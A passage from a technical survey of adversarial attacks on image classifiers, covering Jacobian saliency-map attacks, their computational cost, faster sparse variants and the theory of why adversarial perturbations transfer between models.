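| MNIST, easiest target (Carlini and Wagner) | 17 | 20 |
| MNIST, random target (Carlini and Wagner) | 45 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target (Carlini and Wagner) | 25 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, random target (Carlini and Wagner) | 110 | 58 |
| MNIST, easiest target (Wiyatno and Xu) | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target (Wiyatno and Xu) | 15.5 | 42.2 |

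The two teams disagree about CIFAR-10, but both found that probabilities needed fewer changes on MNIST, the dataset that Papernot and colleagues used.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, identify a weakness in the logit version that may help explain this. If Fⱼ is the probability of class j, the chain rule gives

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over the other classes.

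The derivative of the target's log-probability weights each other class's logit derivative by that class's probability, whereas JSMA's β weights them all equally. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the current label's at a rate of 3, and lowers each of the other eight at a rate of 1. Then α is 1 and β is 3 − 8 = −5, so the pixel meets both of JSMA's conditions, α > 0 and β < 0. But if the network gives nearly all the probability to the current label, brightening the pixel makes the target less likely, because the target's log-probability changes at a rate of about 1 − 3 = −2.

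JSMA works much better against defensive distillation when it uses logits instead of softmax probabilities, because distillation makes the softmax gradient vanish. Wiyatno and Xu attacked an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100. JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of images with probabilities and on 100% with logits.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, which they trained on MNIST to about 99% accuracy. They began with one image of each digit and didn't limit how many pixels the attack could change. The attack was able to make the network classify each image as any of the nine other digits, either by brightening pixels or by darkening them.

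The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. For every image, the attack targeted each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attempts in total, and could brighten up to 112 pixels per attempt. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, with almost the same rate on all three sets. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, and each adversarial example took less than a second to generate.

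The 97.1% is a white-box success rate, so it says nothing about how often these images would fool another model.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing an average of 3.62% of pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information for classifying the image. A simpler possible explanation is that the attack has few pixels to darken, because most of an MNIST image is already black.

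The success rate also depends on the particular LeNet attacked. Combey and colleagues trained their own and ran JSMA with the same 14.5% limit on 9,949 test images. The attack succeeded in 87.34% of attempts and changed 44.63 pixels on average. Against a second, slightly less accurate LeNet, it had a 96.7% success rate on 1,000 images, close to the original result.

JSMA also changes far more pixels than necessary. With a random target on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA on logits. JSMA starts with no pixels selected and adds two at a time, while their attack starts with every pixel free to change and repeatedly freezes the one that contributes least.

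The difference also affects what we can learn about the network from the attack. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a completely black image, and the results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like those digits. They took this as evidence that the saliency map finds the features that matter for each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attack, none of the digits was recognisable. Their network, at least, would label an image as a digit even when the image lacked most of the shape a person would look for.

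Training on adversarial examples from JSMA gave a little protection against the attack. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 of them to the training set, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000, the success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%.

### Whether people can still read the digits

An adversarial digit is useful to the attacker only if people still read it correctly. Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

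Participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. In a second test, 184 participants looked at 1,707 images with varying numbers of brightened pixels. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more.

The threshold is less precise than it looks. Papernot and colleagues grouped the images into five ranges, and the top two ran from 5.61% to 14.29% and from 14.29% to 100%. Accuracy could have started to fall almost anywhere in the top range. Also, 14.29% is 112 of 784 pixels, the most that JSMA could change under the limit in the main experiment.

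Papernot and colleagues conclude that people can't perceive the perturbation, but they only tested whether people could still read the digit. White specks on a black background can be easy to see even when a 4 still looks like a 4. The adversarial images were also rougher than the originals, with a higher sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels in every case. The team suggests using this difference to detect adversarial images, but warns that it may not work in other settings.

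A third test varied θ, which sets how much each chosen pixel changed. Participants read the altered digits about as accurately as the originals when θ was between −0.7 and 0.7. Their accuracy fell to about 90% when θ was −1 or 1.

### Which digits are easy to change

Some digits are much easier to turn into others. Papernot and colleagues measured this with a hardness score for each pair of source class s and target class t:

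H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. To estimate the integral, they ran the attack with nine limits on the number of changed pixels, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and used 9,000 adversarial examples for each limit. Each limit k gives a success rate τₖ and an average distortion εₖ. The trapezoidal rule then gives

H(s, t) ≈ the sum of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (εₖ + εₖ₊₁)/2.

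Suppose three distortion limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 1%, 3% and 5%. The hardness is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.4%. If every success required changing twice as many pixels, the hardness would double.

The score can mislead if an attack rarely succeeds even under the loosest distortion limit. If the success rate for a pair of classes never rises above 10%, the score adds up distortion over only that short range, so it can be low even though the pair is very hard to attack. Scores are comparable only if nearly every attempt succeeds under the loosest limit.

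Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. It was easy to turn other digits into 0, 8 or 9, and very hard to turn them into 1 or 7. The difficult pairs needed more changes before the network stopped classifying the image as the original digit. After that, reaching the target took about as many changes as for easy pairs. Papernot and colleagues link this to the network's greater confidence in some classes.

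The ranking of targets may depend partly on the attack. This version of JSMA can only add white, and a 1 has less white than most digits. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network labeled a completely black image as a 1 and a completely white one as an 8. If LeNet behaved similarly, adding white would tend to push images away from 1 and towards 8, and different targets might be easy for an attack that darkens pixels.

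### Predicting difficulty without an attack

Hardness requires thousands of attacks, and it describes classes, not individual images. Papernot and colleagues wanted a score that a defender could compute for one image in advance. They call it the adversarial distance:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive saliency score) ÷ M

The adversarial distance is 1 minus the fraction of input features that have a positive score for the target class in the saliency map from the first round of the attack. If 98 of 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is 1 − 98/784 = 0.875. A value close to 1 means that few pixels move the image towards the target, so the attack should be hard. In the experiment, the team counted pairs of pixels to match the way JSMA searches. They also propose using the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets to measure the whole network's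 robustness.

To test the prediction, they averaged A over 1,000 images for each pair of classes and compared the grid of averages with the grid of hardness scores. The two grids looked similar, but this supports A only as a predictor for pairs of classes. It doesn't show that A can pick out the vulnerable images within a class, which was its purpose.

The adversarial distance, A, may not reflect how much an image must change, because it counts the helpful pixels but ignores how much each one helps and how far the target class is behind. Two images with the same saliency map but margins of 1 and 10 have the same adversarial distance, even though, by a linear estimate, the second needs a much larger change.

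Later methods use the margin. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks target classes by a linear estimate of the L2 distance to each one. The method found targets that worked on two ImageNet images whose classification AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, had failed to change. Those classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, and AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the top nine.

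In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues use the gap between a model's two largest logits to predict which images are vulnerable to attack. Computing the gap takes one forward pass. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models trained to resist attacks, using an attack to estimate each image's L∞ distance to the decision boundary. The correlation between the gap and this distance reached 0.86, but it was weaker for two of the models.

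Papernot and colleagues tested hardness and adversarial distance on only one small network, with 784-pixel images, and differences between target classes may matter less for larger images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a range of sizes and attacked many networks at each size. Forcing a particular target class required only a modestly larger perturbation than allowing any wrong class, and the gap narrowed as the images got larger. But they measured perturbations in L2, so this result may not hold for an attack like JSMA, which limits the number of pixels changed.

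## Why saliency-map attacks are expensive and what faster versions give up

JSMA alters a handwritten digit in less than a second, but Carlini and Wagner recorded it as failing on every image in their ImageNet comparison because it needed too much computation to run. Each round of the attack computes derivatives and then searches for the best pair of pixels. The derivatives take very little work if the attacker computes only what the saliency map uses. The search is harder to avoid, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of input values.

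### Counting the pairs

An image with M input values has M(M − 1)/2 pairs. JSMA treats the three colour values of a pixel as separate features, so M is three times the number of pixels in a colour image.

| Image | Input values | Pairs | Memory at 4 bytes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 306,936 | 1.2 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 19 MB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 45 GB |
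| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 36 billion | 144 GB |

In the original MNIST experiment, a successful attack changed about 32 pixels, which takes about 16 rounds and 4.9 million pair scores, or slightly fewer because the attack removes used pixels from the search. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 37,000 times as many pairs per round as an MNIST image. Changing 196 of its values would take 98 rounds and about 1.1 trillion scores.

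Carlini and Wagner attacked a network that takes images of the larger ImageNet size, and estimated the work at 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, per round. This is roughly the number of pairs if you count each pair twice.

The program needs 45 GB only if it stores every score at once. It could score the pairs in batches and keep only the best one so far, which would solve the memory problem but not reduce the amount of arithmetic. An attacker could also treat the three colours of a pixel as one feature. The 50,176 pixels of the smaller image would then form 1.26 billion pairs, and their scores would take up 5 GB.

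### Two gradients are enough for one target class

For a network with 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs, the full Jacobian has about 150 million entries. Computing it by backpropagation takes one backward pass per class. Papernot and colleagues instead derived it forwards, following each input's effect through the layers, so the amount of computation scales with the number of inputs.

But the saliency map for a target class t uses only two numbers per input value, α for the target's logit and β for the sum of the others. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

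βᵢ = ∂(Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)/∂xᵢ − αᵢ.

The attacker adds up all the logits, computes one gradient of the total and one of the target's logit, and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose there are three classes, the first is the target, and brightening a pixel changes their logits at rates of 2, −1 and −3. The total changes at a rate of −2 and α is 2, so β is −2 − 2 = −4, which is also the sum of −1 and −3.

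Carlini and Wagner write β in this form, which takes two backward passes per round however many classes the network has. The 16 rounds of a typical MNIST attack therefore need 32 backward passes, about three times as many as ten-step PGD. If the attacker uses probabilities instead of logits, β equals −α and one gradient is enough. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks into interchangeable parts, likewise calls the use of the full Jacobian "a matter of design choice".

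*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives JSMA's cost as O(M²N), where M is the number of pixels and N is the number of classes, on the grounds that there are about M² pairs and scoring each one involves N classes. This is true of a program that sums over the classes again for every pair. But β depends on one input value at a time, so a program can compute it once for each value and reuse it in every pair. Each round then costs two backward passes plus O(M²) for the search, without the factor N.

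### Searching fewer pairs

The attacker can also shorten the search without changing its result. A pair's score is the product of its total α and its total −β. If a third pixel has both a higher α and a lower β than one member of the pair, swapping it in raises both factors, so the original pair wasn't the best. The attacker can therefore discard any pixel that at least two others beat on both counts before the search begins. Sorting the pixels by α is enough to find the remaining ones, though their number depends on the image.

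*Adversarial-Playground* (Norton and Qi, 2017) describes a web tool that demonstrates attacks to students. JSMA was too slow for the tool, so Norton and Qi used an approximate version that ranks pixels by their effect on the target class and only considers pairs with at least one pixel in the top k. With k = 10, for example, an MNIST image has fewer than 8,000 pairs to score instead of 306,936.

They report the same success rate at almost twice the speed. If k was that small, the pair search must have taken only about half of the original running time, with derivatives and other overheads taking the rest. The search therefore dominates the running time only as images get larger than MNIST's.

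The shortcut can miss the best pair. Suppose two pixels each have an α of 3 and a β of −9, so the pair scores 6 × 18 = 108. If the top k contains only pixels with an α of 5 and a β of −1, the best pair available scores 10 × 2 = 20.

### Weighted, Taylor and Maximal JSMA

Other variants keep the pair search and try to choose better pairs, so that the attack needs fewer rounds.

Combey and colleagues introduced two faster versions. JSMA's β weights the other classes equally, whereas Weighted JSMA multiplies each one's derivative by that class's current probability. Taylor JSMA also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by 1 − xᵢ, the amount by which the pixel can still brighten. For example, a pixel at 0.9 with a derivative of 3 can raise the target's logit by only about 0.3, while a black pixel with a derivative of 1 can raise it by about 1. Taylor JSMA would therefore select the black pixel,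 even though JSMA would select the other for its larger derivative.

Neither change requires more gradients. For Weighted JSMA, the attacker multiplies each logit by its class's current probability, treats the probabilities as constants, and differentiates the sum of the products.

The team attacked every wrong class for each correctly classified test image, with a limit of 112 changed values:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
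|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The averages cover only successful attempts. The newer variants succeed on more images, presumably including harder ones, so they probably save more changes than the table shows.

The gain in speed was smaller. For 1,000 MNIST images attacked one at a time, JSMA took 3,964 seconds, Weighted JSMA 3,092 and Taylor JSMA 2,797. Processing all 1,000 images as a single batch saved far more time than either new saliency map, cutting each of the three attacks to about 250 seconds. A batch finishes only when its slowest image does, so saving a few rounds on most images makes little difference to the batch time.

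Maximal JSMA, a variant by Wiyatno and Xu, needs no fixed target. In each round, it scores every pair for every class, for both brightening and darkening, and makes the highest-scoring change. It stops as soon as the network gives any wrong label. Because it compares all the classes, it needs every class's gradient, and its search is roughly O(M²N).

This extra search doesn't always lead to fewer changes. On the same MNIST network, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average, against 17.9 for ordinary JSMA with the easiest target. On CIFAR-10, it changed 19.1 values against 15.5. But ordinary JSMA has to attack all nine wrong classes to find the easiest one, and Maximal JSMA doesn't. Wiyatno and Xu judged speed by the number of changed pixels and gave no running times, so their results don't account for the extra computation in each round.

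Combey and colleagues did time it, on 1,000 images from GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Any wrong label counted as a success:

| Attack | Success | Values changed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 s |
| Non-targeted Weighted JSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 s |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 s |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 s |
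| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 s |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 s |

Non-targeted JSMA lowers the score of the current label instead of raising that of a chosen one. The Taylor version was 5.4 times as fast, and its shorter runs explain only part of the difference. Even if every failed attempt ran to the limit, JSMA would have needed only about 1.5 times as many rounds. The rest probably comes from the code, since the team had to write its own non-targeted JSMA.

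Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their variants, like JSMA, don't scale to large images.

### FastJSMA

FastJSMA is an untargeted attack that removes the pair search. It computes two gradients, one meant to suppress the current class and one meant to raise the others, by differentiating the loss against two sets of labels built from the network's output f(x). For the suppression gradient, it subtracts 1 from the current class's entry in f(x), and for the excitation gradient, it also adds 1 to every other entry.

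The attack divides each gradient by its average size, multiplies the suppression gradient by N, and adds the two together. It then changes the individual pixels with the largest totals, ignoring those below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's calculation, but the two can rank pixels differently. JSMA multiplies its two terms and rejects a pair if either term has the wrong sign. FastJSMA adds them, so a large value in one can outweigh a value with the wrong sign in the other. The factor N also makes the balance between the two gradients depend on the dataset. The suppression gradient's average size is ten times the excitation gradient's on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times on ImageNet, where the excitation gradient has almost no influence.

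The attack also tries several wrong classes in turn, starting with those the network scores highest. For each one, it adds √N to that class in the suppression labels and runs, stopping at the first success. It is meant to try up to about √N classes, or 32 on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 the team allowed ten attempts instead of about three, enough to cover all nine wrong classes.

They tested it on ResNet18, a common image classifier, allowing 8 changed pixels on the CIFAR images and 196 on ImageNet:

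| Dataset | Attack | Success | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 µs |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA (non-targeted) | 43.79% | 11,769 µs |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | JSMA (non-targeted) | 43.87% | 61,166 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 µs |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 µs |

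JSMA and Weighted JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet with a 24 GB graphics card. FastJSMA matched JSMA's success while running about 35 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA fooled the network on 7.6 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images than FastJSMA did, but took about 25 times as long.

Some of these successes did not depend on the saliency map, since changing randomly chosen pixels fooled the network on 7.55% of CIFAR-10 images, 15.31% of CIFAR-100 images and 2.97% of ImageNet images. Gao and colleagues describe both limits as about 0.78% of the pixels, but the ImageNet limit of 196 out of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%.

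The speed-up depends on how well the team implemented JSMA. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, and JSMA changed the same number of pixels in both. With two gradients per round, it should take about the same time on each dataset, while O(M²N) scaling would make it take ten times as long on CIFAR-100. It took 5.2 times as long, which suggests that the team's JSMA did unnecessary separate work for each class. Carlini and Wagner made an earlier public version of JSMA 50 times as fast without affecting its accuracy. That version differs from the team's, so the two speed-ups can't be combined directly, but the speed-up over an efficient JSMA could be quite different.

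FastJSMA also appears to save time by ranking the pixels once per attempt and reusing that ranking, whereas JSMA updates its map after changing each pair. Raising the limit on changed pixels from 2 to 50 raised FastJSMA's success rate from 26.0% to 69.5%, but its average time only from about 318 to 411 µs. The time should have risen much more if FastJSMA computed new gradients after every changed pixel.

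Both gradients contribute, at least on CIFAR-10, where the success rate fell to 35.75% with the suppression gradient alone and 30.66% with the excitation gradient alone. Probing helped by a similar amount, raising the success rate from 35.2% with one attempt to 44.7% with ten. Most of the increase came in the first four attempts.

Gao and colleagues say at the start of their experiments that they examine transferability, but they report no transfer results. Every success in the table is on the same network that the attack used to create the adversarial examples. They compared FastJSMA only with random changes and other versions of JSMA, not with the stronger sparse attacks (those that change few input values).

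### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which freezes pixels instead of adding them, avoids both the Jacobian and the pair search. It uses their L2 attack as its inner step:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change.
2. At the adversarial example it finds, compute the gradient g of the attack's objective.
3. For each free pixel i, multiply gᵢ by its current change δᵢ to estimate how much it contributes.
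4. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value, freeze it, and start again.
5. Stop when the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example.

The attack is slow because it repeats a whole optimisation each time it freezes pixels. Going from 784 free pixels to 16 by freezing one at a time would take 768 runs. To shorten each run, the attack starts from the previous solution instead of the original image. Freezing the pixel that changed least, without considering its gradient, gave perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels.

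With the hardest target on CIFAR-10, the attack changed 24 pixels on average, compared with 150 for JSMA on logits. On ImageNet, it always succeeded, changing an average of 410 pixels (less than 0.5% of the image) for a random target and 5,200 for the network's least likely class.

Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offer a possible reason why removal works better. On five ImageNet models, the gradient ranked pixels to add poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.12 between predicted and actual effects. It ranked changed pixels to remove much better, with a correlation of 0.43 for the standard model and 0.63 to 0.65 for the four defended ones. The removal score was the gradient times the current change, the same kind of product that Carlini and Wagner use. The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the correlation for removal was 0.25 or lower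 on seven of twelve models.

Estimates of the extra time differ. Carlini and Wagner say their L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, and that none of their attacks takes longer than a few minutes per example. Combey and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to make nine examples from one CIFAR-10 image with the L0 attack, or about ten minutes each. Their own variants took 100 seconds for the nine, so the L0 attack was at least 54 times slower.

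Timings of the same saliency attack vary even more. Those 100 seconds come to about 11 seconds per example, while Gao and colleagues timed Weighted JSMA at under 9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, more than a thousand times faster. They allowed only four rounds, which might explain a factor of five. Hardware, batching and code must account for most of the rest, so times from different papers here are a poor basis for comparing attacks.

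### Sparse attacks that use ordinary gradients

Newer attacks get close to the smallest number of changes without a pair search or hundreds of separate optimisations. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation:

the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full change, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Each step moves the image along the gradient of the attack's loss plus the sum of these values, then resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the network, which makes the perturbation sparser, and falls otherwise. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the standard 1,000 steps take 2,000 passes regardless of image size.

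On a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet, σ-zero succeeded on all 1,000 test images, changing a median of 5 colour values in 1.18 seconds per image. A slower attack, which starts from an image the network misclassifies and works back towards the original, changed 7 values in 232 seconds. A faster attack changed 12 in 0.73 seconds. The medians include images the network misclassified before any attack, which count as needing no changes.

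σ-zero can also stop as soon as it meets a fixed limit. With a limit of 100 colour values, it fooled the same network on 99.7% of images in an average of 0.06 seconds. FastJSMA fooled a ResNet18 on 54.89% of images with 196 pixels, in 0.008 seconds. The two evaluations used different graphics cards and may have used different definitions of success, but the gap in success is too large for those differences alone to explain. FastJSMA is faster, but on this evidence it fails on many images where a few hundred more passes would have succeeded.

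*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows more clearly how much an attack loses by never updating its ranking. The paper tested several sparse attacks with a limit of 10,000 steps or queries each. One of them, GreedyPixel, ranks the pixels by saliency on the original image and never revises the order. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a limit of ten pixels, GreedyPixel left 36.8% of images correctly classified, while the paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), left 0.1%. On a standard ImageNet network with a limit of 50 pixels, the figures were 42.2% and 3.3%.

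GRS starts with a random set of changed pixels. At each step it randomly swaps some of them, favouring pixels with promising gradients, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. Like σ-zero, it uses one forward and one backward pass per step, and it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the ImageNet network above, σ-zero left 5.7% of images correctly classified, close to the result for GRS. With only five pixels on the CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero left 26.7% correctly classified and GRS left 6.0%. σ-zero is at a disadvantage in this kind of test because it tries to minimise the number of changes instead of making the best use of a fixed number.

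## What makes a perturbation transfer

The success rates given so far for saliency-map attacks and other sparse attacks were all measured on the model the attacker used to build the examples. To fool a different model, a perturbation must point in a direction that model is also sensitive to, and it must be long enough to cross that model's decision boundary. Lengthening a perturbation takes almost no extra computation, but finding a direction that both models are sensitive to is harder.

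### The rise in the victim's loss

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an estimate of how much a transferred perturbation raises the victim's loss. Let ℓ be the victim's loss and ℓ̂ the surrogate's. If the victim's loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation δ raises it by about δ · ∇ℓ. The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ and follows the surrogate's gradient instead. With an L2 budget of ε, the perturbation is

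δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ ÷ ‖∇ℓ̂‖.

Substituting this into δ · ∇ℓ gives

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · R, where R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) ÷ (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖).

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the attack would lower the victim's loss. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

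Suppose the victim's gradient has a norm of 2 and ε is 0.5. A white-box attacker has an alignment of 1 and raises the loss by 1.0. An attacker using a surrogate with an alignment of 0.2 raises it by only 0.2, and would need an ε of 2.5, five times as large, to match the white-box attack.

Whether the label changes also depends on the victim's margin. If the victim has two classes and the loss is minus the score for the true label, the label changes once the loss rises by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.8, the white-box attacker needs a budget of 0.4 and the transfer attacker needs 2.0. In general, the distance to the victim's boundary along the surrogate's gradient equals the linear estimate of the victim's minimal perturbation divided by R.

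For an L∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so how much the victim's loss rises depends on where those signs match the victim's. If they match on pixels that hold 60% of the victim's total absolute gradient and differ on the other 40%, the transferred perturbation raises the loss 20% as much as a white-box attack would.

### Gradient size, alignment and loss variability

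Demontis and colleagues measured two factors from the formula, the size of the victim's input gradient and the gradient alignment. They also measured the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is the variance of the loss at an image across surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. An attack that takes many steps climbs towards a peak of the surrogate's loss. If training the surrogate on a different sample would move that peak, the victim's loss probably doesn't peak in the same place.

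The experiments used classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogates were trained on 5,900 images and the victims on 5,900 different ones, and everything was repeated ten times. The classifiers included linear models, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model simple and smooth.

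These are the results for one type, the linear support vector machine (SVM), with an L2 budget of 1:

| Surrogate | Victim | Alignment | Victim's error, transfer attack | Victim's error, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularised | Weakly regularised | 0.14 | 9% | 96% |
| Strongly regularised | Weakly regularised | 0.32 | 28% | 96% |
| Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised | 0.35 | 5% | 19% |
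| Strongly regularised | Strongly regularised | 0.88 | 14% | 19% |

The transfer attacks achieved 9%, 29%, 26% and 74% of the white-box error, closely following the alignment. Two weakly regularised SVMs with identical settings had an alignment of only 0.14 because they were trained on different images. The weakly regularised victim misclassified adversarial examples from the strongly regularised surrogate three times as often as those from a surrogate with the victim's settings.

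Across all surrogate-victim pairs with usable gradients, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with this ratio of errors. In a second experiment, on classifiers that detect Android malware, the correlation was 0.69. Alignment predicts how much of the white-box damage remains after transfer, not the transfer rate. In the table, the pair with an alignment of 0.88 has half the transferred error of the pair with 0.32, because the first pair's victim is much less sensitive.

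The size of the victim's gradient predicted vulnerability only among models of the same type. Demontis and colleagues report that, for an SVM with a curved boundary, stronger regularisation reduced the average gradient from 0.16 to 0.08 and the white-box error at a budget of 1 from 17% to 10%. But weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients and wasn't the easiest model to fool, which is possible because models also differ in their margins.

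The evidence that loss variability affects transfer is weaker. On the digits, the strongly regularised surrogate had the less variable loss and transferred better for every type of model. At a budget of 2, the average victim error was 69% with the strongly regularised linear SVM as surrogate and 22% with the weakly regularised one. For neural networks, the corresponding errors were 66% and 56%. However, regularisation also improved alignment, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variability.

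Simpler surrogates also stop improving transfer when they are too simple to do the task well. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built FGSM examples on a LeNet with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. These examples fooled a ResNet-20 in 29.0% of cases, compared with 72.0% for examples built on a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy.

A correlation between alignment and transfer could have some other cause, such as general similarity between the models. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tests this by changing alignment directly. The researchers trained eight pairs of LeNets on MNIST to have parallel Jacobians and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019)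 uses the same idea as a defence by training models with dissimilar gradients, so that an example that fools one doesn't fool the other.

Researchers still explain transfer by gradient alignment, though it may be less informative for models trained to resist attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that such models have gradients close to zero on many pixels, and proposes that researchers compare which pixels an attacker can use, rather than exact gradient values.

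### Shared adversarial directions

Alignment compares one direction from each model, but an attacker who is allowed a larger perturbation than necessary doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimate how many directions would work. Moving in a direction with alignment a to the gradient raises a linear loss a times as fast as moving along the gradient. They prove that at most 1/a² mutually perpendicular directions can each have an alignment of at least a, as long as the input has that many dimensions.

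An attacker whose budget is five times the minimal perturbation can use any direction whose alignment with the gradient is at least 0.2. At most 1/0.2² = 25 mutually orthogonal directions can be that closely aligned. With a budget of ten times the minimum, the limit rises to 100. The number of adversarial dimensions therefore depends on the budget as well as the model.

On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled a small fully connected network (the surrogate). Of these, 25 also fooled a deeper network (the victim). Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time, so the adversarial examples fill a connected region.

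The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images. For these networks, the attack found 15 directions on the surrogate, but only about two transferred. The attack also had a large budget, an L2 change of 5, which is as large as shifting every pixel of the digit by 0.18.

Some of these shared directions come from the data rather than the models. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and moved each image a distance of 4 along it towards the other class. This attack needs no surrogate or gradient. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Linear and quadratic models that ignored the difference between the averages had low accuracy, so an accurate model of either kind was bound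 to share this weakness.

### Cases where transfer fails

Two accurate, vulnerable models don't necessarily share adversarial examples. If one model used only the left half of each image and another only the right half, an example built on one wouldn't affect the other.

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a less obvious case in which both models receive every pixel. They again used 3s and 7s, and trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of two pixels. On the ordinary images, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two values identifies the digit perfectly, but a weighted sum doesn't help, so the quadratic model relied on the two pixels and the linear model ignored them.

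A standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, while flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither change transferred to the other model, and an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

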